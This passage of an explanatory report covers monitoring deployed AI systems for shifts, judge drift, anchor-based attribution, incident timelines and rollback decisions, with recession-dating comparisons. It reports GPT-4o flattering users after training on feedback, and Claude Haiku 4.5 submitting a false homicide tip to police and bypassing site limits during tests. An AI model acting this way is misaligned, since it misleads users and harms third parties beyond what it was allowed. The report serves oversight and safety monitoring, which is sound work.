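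The tuned detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. A team that retrained after each of these alarms would have used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. On the STAGGER streams, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. Retraining only when the monitor attributed the change to the relation between inputs and labels gave the same accuracy on SEA and STAGGER as retraining after every alarm, so the benefit of diagnosis in this benchmark was that it saved labels.

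The monitor needed 500 to 1,650 cases after a change to diagnose it, because it compares whole blocks of data. Oda's version of WATCH, an earlier method, detected the STAGGER changes within 34 to 51 cases and the input changes within 55 to 103, but it missed three of five SEA changes and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams. A delay of 1,000 cases is minutes for the assistant but 50 days for a clinic that sees 20 patients a day.

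Late labels again add their full delay to the detection of a change in the relation. The monitor detected the change after 1,300 cases with immediate labels, after 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. It detected changes in the inputs as quickly as before, because this requires no labels. A verdict of "only the inputs changed" is therefore provisional until the labels arrive. In INSECTS, a real sensor dataset with five documented changes, both the inputs and the relation changed every time. With late labels, the monitor would presumably have reported the change in the inputs first and corrected its verdict later.

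This method is poorly suited to rare behaviour. If the assistant's harmful rate tripled and the inputs did not help predict which tasks were harmful, the change in the relation would measure about 0.000003. In one of Oda's tests where the relation did not change, the estimates varied by up to 0.002 in either direction, several hundred times as much.

### When the judge changes

A change in the relation can also come from whoever assigns the labels. Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused forest types in part of a land-cover dataset, affecting 22% of the cases. No monitor of the inputs could detect the swap. The two classifiers detected it clearly, but they would have given the same result if the forests themselves had changed.

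For language models, the labels often come from a judge, which its supplier may update without notice. The scores then change even though the graded system has not, which is known as *judge drift*. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges grade the same research proposals. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed with the new version. Some turnover occurs even when the same version grades twice, so the last column gives the turnover in excess of that amount.

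| Judge update | Average score | Top 30% replaced | Beyond normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

The worst problems don't show up in the averages. Gemma's average hardly moved, but its ranking changed a lot. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still fitted each one. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the scores if only the average has moved, regrading with the new judge if the order has changed, and not using a judge that no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

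They propose testing a new judge on fixed examples, called *anchors*, before using it. The test needs at least about 24 anchors and takes about 200 calls to the judge. Its results may not carry over exactly to other work. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on a wider set of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change.

### Regrading anchors during monitoring

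Testing a judge before use requires knowing that it is about to change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, a study from June 2026, deals with unannounced changes by regrading anchors throughout the monitoring period:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operators set aside a fixed set of outputs that people have graded. They record the average gap between the judge's grades and the human ones.
2. For every five new outputs, the current judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor.
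3. An e-process bets that the gap has moved. Each regrading multiplies the gambler's fortune by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) for a bet that the judge has become stricter, or 1 − λ(g₀ − g) for a bet that it has become more lenient. Here g₀ is the original average gap, g is the new gap, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a stake based only on earlier regradings.
4. Other e-processes bet that the grades of new outputs have fallen, with a separate bet for each topic and grading criterion.

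There are ten bets on the judge, one for each direction on each of the five criteria. A bet raises an alarm only if it turns £1 into £100, which keeps the chance of any of the ten ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%.

A change in the graded system cannot affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. But a change in the judge can also lower the grades of new outputs and trigger the system test. The attribution rule therefore includes a *guard window* of W outputs:

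- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "no change".
- If the judge test raises an alarm before the system test, or no more than W outputs after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the system test raises an alarm and the judge test stays silent for the next W outputs, the verdict is "system".

Li tried this on graded assistant answers and on summaries, in streams of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300. The main setup used 200 anchors. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and graded slightly more leniently. In another, the same judge received a stricter grading prompt. The next table compares three tests on the same regraded anchors for the assistant answers. Each condition had 60 runs, and the table gives the median delay in outputs.

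| Test | False alarms | New judge: detected, delay | Stricter prompt: detected, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's e-process | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 |

The z-test compared recent gaps with the original average at the 5% level after every regrading, which is the same mistake as the daily significance test. In 16 of the 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened. Page–Hinkley needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold and still missed most of the subtle changes. On the summaries, the z-test raised false alarms in 67% of streams, while the e-process and Page–Hinkley did so in 3%. The e-process detected the new judge in 83% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 40%, and both always detected the stricter prompt.

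The rule can give the wrong verdict even when a change in the judge is detected. The stricter prompt is the better test of the rule, because the system test detects only falling grades, so a more lenient judge cannot trigger it. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered the grades more, the wider window reduced the errors from 5 to none.

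In half of those 120 runs the system had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those runs, so operators would learn of the system's decline only after dealing with the judge. In the 60 runs on the assistant answers where only the system had changed, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the system in 41, missed the change in 17 and attributed it to the judge in 2.

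With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed an artificial drop in the judge's grades to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. This was mainly because regrading was slower. On the assistant answers, the judge test raised its alarm after about 21 regradings, compared with 24 in the main setup, but those 21 were spread over 420 outputs instead of 120. A small anchor set may also not include the kind of output that the judge now grades differently. Li's judge test pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a change confined to one of them. The human grades can also go out of date if standards change.

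### What attribution costs in time

The guard window delays a verdict against the system by W outputs, but it does not delay the alarm. In Li's tests, the widest window was a quarter of the stream.

For rare behaviour the wait can be much longer. If harm tripled, the stronger classifier's flags would raise an alarm after about 10.5 days. They would do the same if the classifier started to wrongly flag 2.6 harmless tasks in 100,000 instead of 1. If the operators have the classifier regrade one harmless anchor for every five tasks, it will regrade 20,000 a day and produce only 0.2 false flags a day before the change and 0.52 after. CUSUM needs about 33 days to detect that rise, so the guard window would have to last about 23 days. The anchor set would also have to be huge, because 200 harmless tasks would probably never produce a false flag.

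Confirmed cases, which false flags do not affect, would settle the question sooner, after 18.6 days on average if harm has tripled.

A replay can be faster still if the operators have kept the old versions of the model and judge. They would have to replay about 460,000 tasks to find the 14 or so cases needed to detect a tripling, but they could run many of them at once. To isolate a change in the model, they can run the old and new models on the same stored tasks, with the same judge and surrounding software. To isolate a change in the judge, they can give the same stored outputs to the old and new judges. To isolate a change in the users, they can run one model and one judge on older and newer tasks. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) also call for placebo controls, such as a comparison with an update that should not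 affect the behaviour, to show how much the results vary even without a relevant change.

Operators can take some measures before they know the cause. For example, they can require a person to approve each flagged task before the assistant carries it out. This limits the harm whether the model or its users changed, and wastes only a few reviews a day if the classifier was at fault. If harm has tripled, waiting out a 23-day guard window before acting would allow about 46 more harmful tasks than normal.

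Retraining the model and replacing the judge each fix only one cause of a shift, so operators have to identify the cause first. They also have to do this before resetting the monitor's baseline. If harm has actually risen but operators blame the judge and accept its new scores as normal, the monitor will treat the higher rate of harm as normal.

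## How long shifts in deployed language models took to find

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published dates to show how long a problem lasted before the company dealt with it. In three, a publicly used language model became worse or changed its manner. The fourth, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was a single action in a company's own test, so it isn't evidence of a shift, but it shows how long the company took to deal with a failure that no user could have noticed.

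| | GPT-4o update | Claude faults | Claude Code changes | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 24, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | March 4, 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
| First sign | Testers' doubts before launch | Users' complaints in early August | Users' complaints in March | A spam mark in police records |
| Investigation | April 25–27 | From late August | From early March | A review of test records, begun in July |
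| Problem identified | April 27 | Early September | During April | September 28 |
| Last repair | April 29 | September 18 | April 20 | September 28 (test stopped) |
| Start to last repair | 5 days | 44 days | 47 days | 72 days |

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), user complaints early that month were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

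Suppose a misrouted request was ten times as likely as a normal one to draw a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, complaints would rise by only 7%, which a busy week could also cause. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On the same assumption, complaints would then have more than doubled.

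By then, updates on August 25 and 26 had caused two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It removed the stray characters 8 days after they first appeared. It corrected the routing 30 days after that fault began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. The compiler fault lasted 9 or 10 days in Haiku 3.5 and about 18 days in Opus 3.

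The complaints went unexplained for so long partly because the company's evaluations did not show the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end well. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The complaints contradicted one another because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others had none. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change.

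Engineers finally settled the matter by finding the causes rather than counting bad answers. For the compiler fault, they wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on the specialised chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. This was difficult because the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the update there as a precaution. For Opus 3, the evidence was user reports consistent with the fault.

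### Three changes to Claude Code

Something similar happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It restored the old setting on April 7, after 34 days.
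- On March 26, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A programming error cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The error lasted 15 days.
- On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. In combination with other changes to the prompt, this made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after 4 days.

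The company started investigating complaints in early March, but again could not at first distinguish them from ordinary variation. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together the changes looked like a vague general decline.

Anthropic missed the three shifts for different reasons. Its internal tests had already measured a slight loss of ability at the lower reasoning setting, but it judged the loss worth the speed. Most users kept the new default, which might have looked like approval, and only their complaints showed that they would have preferred the slower setting. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test did not catch the error in clearing old reasoning. Two unrelated experiments, one limited to staff, then made the error hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.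 The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared in both models tested, which makes it less likely to be a chance result from running many evaluations.

At least one user measured the change from outside Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions, which found that the agent had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. This is a useful proxy signal because it can be measured without judging whether the resulting code was good. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found. InfoQ also relays one user's report that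 instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after April 20, so the last repair may have been less complete than the date suggests.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI found its problem much faster. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company watched user feedback and internal signals for two days and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that it needed to act. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

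In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on April 29, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, is more informative about detection. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. An A/B test with a small group of users also went well. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

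OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by how often people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the update had introduced those same button presses as a reward in training. A model trained to please people will probably do better on a measure of how pleased they are. Running the A/B test on more users would not have fixed this weakness, and would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

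The flattery was discovered soon after launch, probably in large part because it was so widespread. It could appear in almost any conversation with the new version, whereas the routing fault at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

### The police tip

Anthropic's test records contained the whole episode as soon as Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip. The test instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* points out that they did not forbid submitting a form. An automatic check of the record against those instructions might therefore have found nothing wrong.

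The other early signal was the spam mark in the police records, which kept the tip from reaching an investigator. That limited the harm, but it also meant that no detective looked into the tip and complained about the wasted time.

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic's review of its records concentrated at first on cybersecurity tests and later expanded to tests on live websites. The review reached the false homicide tip on September 28. Anthropic then stopped the testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, which cites the police. The police date Anthropic's warning to October 7, while ITmedia gives October 8 and adds that the company completed technical checks first. Anthropic could recognise the problem by reading the record, but took another nine or ten days to confirm it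 and tell the people affected.

Anthropic has since introduced measures to detect and block such actions. In a retest, these measures stopped every reported case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how many unfamiliar ones the measures would catch.

### Why larger evaluations would have helped so little

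Suppose an evaluation has right-or-wrong items, and a company runs it on the old and new versions of a system. If the versions score p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% with that power takes about 3,750 items per version. With 500 items per version, an evaluation would detect that fall about one time in six. A drop the size of the one Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code could therefore easily go undetected in several evaluations of ordinary length.

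A fault that affects only a small share of requests is far harder to find. The next table applies the formula, starting from a normal score of 70% and assuming that misrouted answers failed 30 percentage points more often. Anthropic did not publish the actual difference.

| Which requests the evaluation tests | Fall in the average score | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.24 points | About 570,000 |
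| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 4.8 points | About 1,500 |
| Only requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 points | About 40 |

The number of items required grows with the inverse square of the affected share, so a share ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many items. Using the same items for both versions removes some of the noise. If only a tenth of the items changed verdict between runs, 136,000 would be enough instead of 570,000, but that is still too many for a daily test.

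Detecting a shift takes far fewer requests if the company looks for the affected slice instead of relying on one overall average. If it recorded which type of server handled each request, it could compare the groups directly. About 21 misrouted requests would be enough to detect a 30-point gap, as long as they were otherwise like the rest, and a random sample of 2,600 requests would contain that many. Nobody knows beforehand which grouping matters, but a company could test 100 of them, with a significance level strict enough to allow for all the tests, using about 2.4 times as many requests. That is 6,300 requests, about a ninetieth of what the overall average would need. These figures are rough because the affected groups are so small, and somebody still has to grade the answers.

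Sometimes an evaluation contains none of the affected cases, so adding more items doesn't help. A test that never leaves a session idle for an hour can't detect the Claude Code error, and a test run on separate, correctly configured servers can't detect a fault in the production servers. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run its quality evaluations continuously on production systems. Those evaluations can include affected requests, but if only 0.8% of requests are affected, the average score would barely change, so the company would also need to break down the results.

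### What outsiders can tell

Users and independent researchers have less information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined what nine model developers and seven companies that host other firms' models disclose about changes after release. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The table gives some of the results for the nine developers.

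| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general model name currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A way to check that the model being served is the one in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

A model can change while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while documenting ten releases under it. Release notes reliably cover new models and prices, but only three or four of the nine developers studied (the study gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of an existing version. None of the seven developers with a comparable consumer chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is running.

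Testing a model independently can also break a contract with its developer. Abraham and Bucknall count six developers whose terms restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's do so explicitly. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, which a developer could interpret broadly enough to cover comparing models.

The zero in the last row concerns what developers publish. Abraham and Bucknall did not test whether anyone would notice a changed model, so an outsider may still detect a change that no document mentions. Fixed-prompt tests can detect such changes, but the cases above would have been hard to catch this way. Of 250 test requests to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, about two would have gone to the wrong servers. The 2026 changes did not affect the API, which such tests usually use.

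Stronger checks are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that it is identical to the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall also propose requiring providers to disclose changes to system prompts, routing and similar components within a fixed period. Under such a rule, users could have checked whether their problems began around the traffic change of August 29 or the prompt change of April 16. Disclosure would have helped less with the original misrouting, because Anthropic did not know about it.

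### The shifts that nobody found

These four cases are a selected sample. Each is public because somebody found the problem and the company chose to describe it, so the table cannot include a shift that no one has noticed, however long it has lasted. The selection is even stronger for recent cases, because a fault that began in the summer of 2026 and takes a year to find cannot have been reported yet.

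The January 2026 incident in Anthropic's security tests went unnoticed for about seven months. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert told Reuters he suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

The fastest detections are probably missing from the published cases too, because a company that notices a bad update within an hour and reverses it has little reason to publish an account of it. The range of 5 to 72 days therefore cannot be used to estimate an industry average. Three of the four cases come from one company, which may reflect its willingness to publish as much as the number of its faults.

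## Acting on an alarm or waiting for confirmation

Operators often cannot confirm an early alarm right away, so they have to decide whether to withdraw a model that may be sound or keep it in service and risk harm. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within five days of launch, while Anthropic took weeks to distinguish complaints about Claude from ordinary variation.

### When acting costs less than waiting

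Suppose the stronger classifier's flags have raised an alarm about the AI assistant. The operators can roll back to the model's previous version at once or wait d days for the labels. Let p be the probability that the shift is real, L the extra harm it does each day, and C the harm done by a needless rollback.

If the operators wait, the expected cost is p × L × d, because the extra harm occurs only if the shift is real. If they act, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A justified rollback costs money too, but the operators would have to pay for it after the wait as well, so it drops out of the comparison. Acting is cheaper when pLd > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

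p > C / (C + Ld).

Suppose each harmful task causes a loss of 5 units. A tripling adds two harmful tasks a day, so L is 10. If a needless rollback causes as much loss as ten harmful tasks, C is 50.

| Days until confirmation | Extra harm during the wait if the shift is real | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 71% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% |
| 14 | 140 | 26% |
| 365 | 3,650 | 1.4% |

Operators need less evidence to justify acting on an alarm when confirmation takes longer. If it takes two days, they should be fairly sure the alarm is real before they roll the model back, but if it takes 14 days, they should act even if the alarm is more likely to be false than true.

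This conclusion is weaker if the loss from a needless rollback grows with the wait. Suppose that switching versions causes a loss of 8 units and that the old version, being less capable, adds 3 more each day until the labels show that the alarm was false. The total for a 14-day wait is again 50, and the threshold is still 26%. The total for a two-day wait is only 14, which lowers the threshold from 71% to 41%. The threshold never falls below 3/13, or 23%, however long confirmation takes.

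### How likely the alarm is to be right

Over many alarms, p depends on how often real shifts occur compared with false alarms. If the detector catches all s real shifts a year and raises f false alarms a year, the share of its alarms that are right is

p = s / (s + f).

With one real shift and one false alarm a year, half the alarms are right, and if confirmation takes 14 days, the operators should act without waiting for it. If real shifts come only once in five years, 17% of alarms are right and the operators should wait. A stricter threshold, with one false alarm in ten years, would raise that share to 67% but delay alarms based on flags by about four more days.

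For a single alarm, Bayes' rule combines what the operators believed beforehand with the strength of the new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | shift) / P(evidence | no shift).

Suppose the supplier installed a new version ten days ago, and experience suggests that one new version in ten triples the harmful rate. The odds beforehand are 1 to 9. Since then the stronger classifier has flagged 28 tasks, compared with an average of 18 in ten normal days and 34 in ten days after a tripling. That count is

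(34/18)²⁸ × e⁻¹⁶ ≈ 6.1

times as probable after a tripling as without one. The odds rise to 6.1/9, or 0.68, which makes p about 40%. That is enough to act on at a 14-day wait but not at a two-day wait. If only one new version in a hundred caused such a shift, the same 28 flags would give a p of about 6%, and the operators should wait in both cases. Shiryaev's rule makes this kind of update every day.

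The p in the rule has to be the probability that harm has risen, which is lower than the probability that something has changed. Suppose the operators thought beforehand that the classifier was as likely to start producing the same number of extra flags by mistake as harm was to triple. The probability that harm has tripled is then 30% instead of 40%.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for evidence that arrives during the wait. Suppose a reviewer can read the flagged tasks in one day and judge correctly, nine times in ten, whether harm has risen. With p at 40%, the expected costs, excluding the reviewer's pay, are as follows.

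| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait 14 days for the labels | 56 |
| Roll back at once | 30 |
| Have the tasks read for a day, then follow the reviewer's verdict | 12 |

The last figure includes 4 units for harm during the day of reading, about 5 for real shifts that the reviewer dismisses, and 3 for false alarms that the reviewer confirms. Reading first has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 4% and 66%. The 26% threshold is therefore right only if operators have no quick way to learn more.

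The assistant's operators can reverse a rollback the next day, but they cannot retrieve private data that has reached an outside service. If they gave such leaks five times the weight, L would be 50 and the threshold for a 14-day wait would fall from 26% to 7%. The weight needs a limit, because a large enough L would justify a rollback after every alarm. With one false alarm a month, the operators would then take a sound model out of service twelve times a year. Some responses are also irreversible, such as deleting the old version of the model.

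Operators need much less evidence to act when the response is easy to reverse. If they keep the old version running, can switch to it within minutes, and lose little quality by doing so, C might be 5 instead of 50. With a 14-day wait, the threshold would then be 3%. Preparing a fast rollback before any alarm may therefore help more than improving the detector, because it lets operators act on early, uncertain alarms.

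### Two-stage alarms

Operators can make the reviewer's reading a permanent part of the monitor. A sensitive first alarm then triggers a second, closer check, and the operators roll the model back only if that check confirms the shift. The next table compares four arrangements for the assistant, all starting from the stronger classifier's flags. The strict threshold allows at most one false alarm a year on average, and the sensitive one allows one a month.

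| Arrangement | Time from a tripling to the rollback | Needless rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only, strict threshold | 10.5 days | 1 a year |
| Flags only, sensitive threshold | 6 days | 12 a year |
| Sensitive threshold, then a one-day reading | About 8 days | 1.2 a year |
| Sensitive threshold, then an alarm from confirmed cases | 18.6 days | Fewer than 1 a year |

With the one-day reading, the operators usually roll back on day 7. In one case in ten, the reviewer wrongly dismisses the alarm and the operators have to wait for confirmed cases, which raises the average time to rollback to about 8 days. That is more than two days faster than with the strict threshold, with almost as few needless rollbacks. However, about a dozen times a year the reviewer does the reading and finds nothing.

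Most first alarms in this arrangement are false. If one real shift happens each year, the reviewer sees about 13 first alarms a year, and each has an 8% chance of being right. If the reviewer agrees with an alarm, the chance rises to 43%. More than half of the rollbacks would still be needless, but at these costs it is worth rolling back whenever the reviewer agrees.

A second stage helps only if it uses new evidence. CUSUM already detects a shift as quickly as the flags allow, so a second test on the same flags cannot beat a single well-chosen threshold. The reviewer's errors must also be independent of the classifier's, so the reviewer should not see the classifier's scores before making a judgement.

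### Partial responses

Operators can also respond partially, by requiring a person's approval before the assistant sends anything to an outside service, or by rolling back the model for half of the users. Suppose the approval rule would stop 80% of the extra harm and cost 10 units if the alarm proved false. The partial rollback would stop half of the extra harm at half the cost of a full rollback. The table gives the expected cost of each response over 14 days, counting the cost of the response itself only when the alarm is false.

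| Response | p = 5% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 | 56 | 112 |
| Require approval | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Roll back half of the users | 27 | 43 | 61 |
| Roll back everyone | 48 | 30 | 10 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 8%, the approval rule when p is between 8% and 59%, and a full rollback when p is higher. A good partial measure therefore lowers the threshold for taking any action, in this example from 26% to about 8%, and raises the threshold for a full rollback from 26% to 59%.

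A half rollback never gives the smallest loss, because its loss is always midway between those of waiting and a full rollback. Operators can improve on that midpoint by choosing which users to roll back, for instance by starting with customers whose data are most sensitive. They can also use the half rollback as an experiment by assigning users to the two versions at random. A change in the users or the classifier would then affect both groups, while a fault in the new version would affect only the group using it.

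This experiment is slow when harm is rare. If the new version tripled the rate of harm, its group would produce 1.5 harmful tasks a day and the other group 0.5. Reaching 20-to-1 evidence that the groups differ would take about 11 days of cases, plus the 14-day lag. Replaying stored tasks through both versions, as described earlier, would be faster.

Closer review doesn't stop harm by itself, but it shortens the wait for confirmation. If the operators moved investigators from other work and cut the confirmation lag from 14 days to 5, the expected loss from waiting at a p of 40% would fall from 56 to 20, which is less than the expected loss from an immediate full rollback.

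Partial responses also change the evidence collected afterwards. Operators have to keep the extra cases from closer review out of the regular count. Under the approval rule, a person may stop the assistant when it tries to send private data. If the monitor doesn't count these blocked attempts, the rate of harmful behaviour will appear to fall even though the model has not improved.

### Recession dating

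Economists have dealt with a similar problem in identifying recessions for decades, and they have kept the records needed to check their methods. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. Recessions are infrequent, the committee announces its decisions months or years later, and government agencies revise the data in the meantime.

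Chauvet and Hamilton (2005), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, describe a drawback of this caution. The committee did not announce until July 2003 that a recession had ended in November 2001. Many Americans still believed in 2003 that the country was in recession, and that belief may have influenced tax cuts and California's election for governor.

Chauvet and Hamilton apply Bayes' rule to growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Between 1947 and 2004, the committee classified 45 of 229 quarters as recession, so the probability of a recession before looking at GDP growth is 20%. Growth averaged −1.2% a year in recession quarters and +4.5% in the others, but it varied so much that GDP rose in 15 of the 45 recession quarters.

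A single quarter is therefore weak evidence. Growth has to be below −3.4% in one quarter before a recession is more likely than not, but two quarters in a row at −1.8% give the same confidence. This is because 78% of recession quarters are followed by another, so each bad quarter makes it more likely that the one before it was also part of a recession.

For this reason, Chauvet and Hamilton wait one more quarter before they judge the current one. The wait adds another growth figure and gives the statistical agency time to revise its first estimate, which is often poor. They conclude that waiting reduces the risk of misclassifying the quarter.

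They also use separate thresholds, declaring a recession when its probability rises above 65% and declaring it over when the probability falls below 35%. In between, the previous declaration stands, so a probability that hovers around 50% does not cause contradictory announcements. Operators could likewise use separate thresholds when deciding whether to restore a model after a rollback.

Chauvet and Hamilton tested the rule on dated snapshots of GDP data from 1968 to 2004. It would have announced two turning points a quarter later than the committee did and two others a quarter earlier. It would also have announced the start of the 1980 recession two quarters earlier and the end of the 2001 recession four quarters earlier. It would have announced the remaining turning points in the same quarter as the committee.

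A monthly version of the rule combines sales, income, employment and industrial production into a probability of recession. If the probability for a month passes 65%, it is recalculated with another month of data, and a recession is declared only if the result is still above 65%. This delays the announcement from about two months after the month in question to about three, but Chauvet and Hamilton judge the gain in precision to be worth the extra month. In a test on original data, the rule identified two of four recession starts before the committee did and the other two at the same time. It identified the ends 3 to 17 months sooner than the committee.

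Chauvet and Piger (2005), in *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, ran a similar test over 30 years with two methods. Both methods identified the committee's turning points accurately and were clearly faster than the committee at identifying the ends of recessions. Neither produced a false positive, which is encouraging, but by the rule of three, 30 years without one are still compatible with a false alarm about once a decade.

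Other economists have used the detectors described earlier to find turning points in the business cycle. Golosnoy and Hogrefe (2009), in *Sequential Methodology for Signaling Business Cycle Turning Points*, adapted CUSUM and report that it performed well compared with an established method of the kind Chauvet and Hamilton use. Li, Sheng and Yang (2021), in *Monitoring recessions*, used a Bayesian quickest-detection rule to balance accuracy against speed. They tested it on four monthly indexes and the past five recessions, and it gave dates similar to the committee's.

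### The advantage of hindsight

As with revised labels, testing a method on today's records can make it look better than it would have been at the time. Chauvet and Hamilton warn that such a test of their own rule would use corrected GDP figures and parameters estimated from later years. With the figures published in 1992, it would have been hard to recognise that the 1990–91 recession was over.

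Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, therefore separates the calls he simulated for the years before 2005 from those he has published live since then. He never revises an index value after publishing it. The live record contains two recessions:

| Turning point | Date of the call | Time since the end of that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Recession began in the fourth quarter of 2007 | January 30, 2009 | 13 months |
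| Recession ended in the second quarter of 2009 | April 30, 2010 | 10 months |
| Recession began in the first quarter of 2020 | July 30, 2020 | 4 months |
| Recession ended in the second quarter of 2020 | January 28, 2021 | 7 months |

The planned wait of one quarter explains only part of these delays. In 2008 the evidence took much longer than a quarter to pass the threshold, which is now 67% instead of 65%. The live calls were no slower than the six simulated calls of a recession's start, which took between about 4 and 14 months, but two recessions are very few to judge by.

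A correct alarm can also give the wrong starting date. In the simulation, Hamilton's rule placed the start of one recession in the last quarter of 1989, while the committee chose July 1990. A similar error in dating a change in an AI model's behaviour could lead operators to blame the wrong release.

Output in the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, was so extreme that it badly distorted the estimates of what normal growth and recessions look like. Hamilton had re-estimated these parameters after every GDP report, but he has since kept them fixed. One unusual week could similarly distort a monitor's baseline if operators update it automatically.

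Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, show how large an effect hindsight can have. They built 4,356 indicators from GDP figures as first published and combined each with 2,500 thresholds, giving about 10.9 million rules. Of these, 137,457 identified all 12 recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false positive. Sikand and Zhang kept the two with the best combination of speed and consistent timing. On average, these two signalled a recession 3.04 months after it began, compared with 6.3 months for the committee's announcements since 1979.

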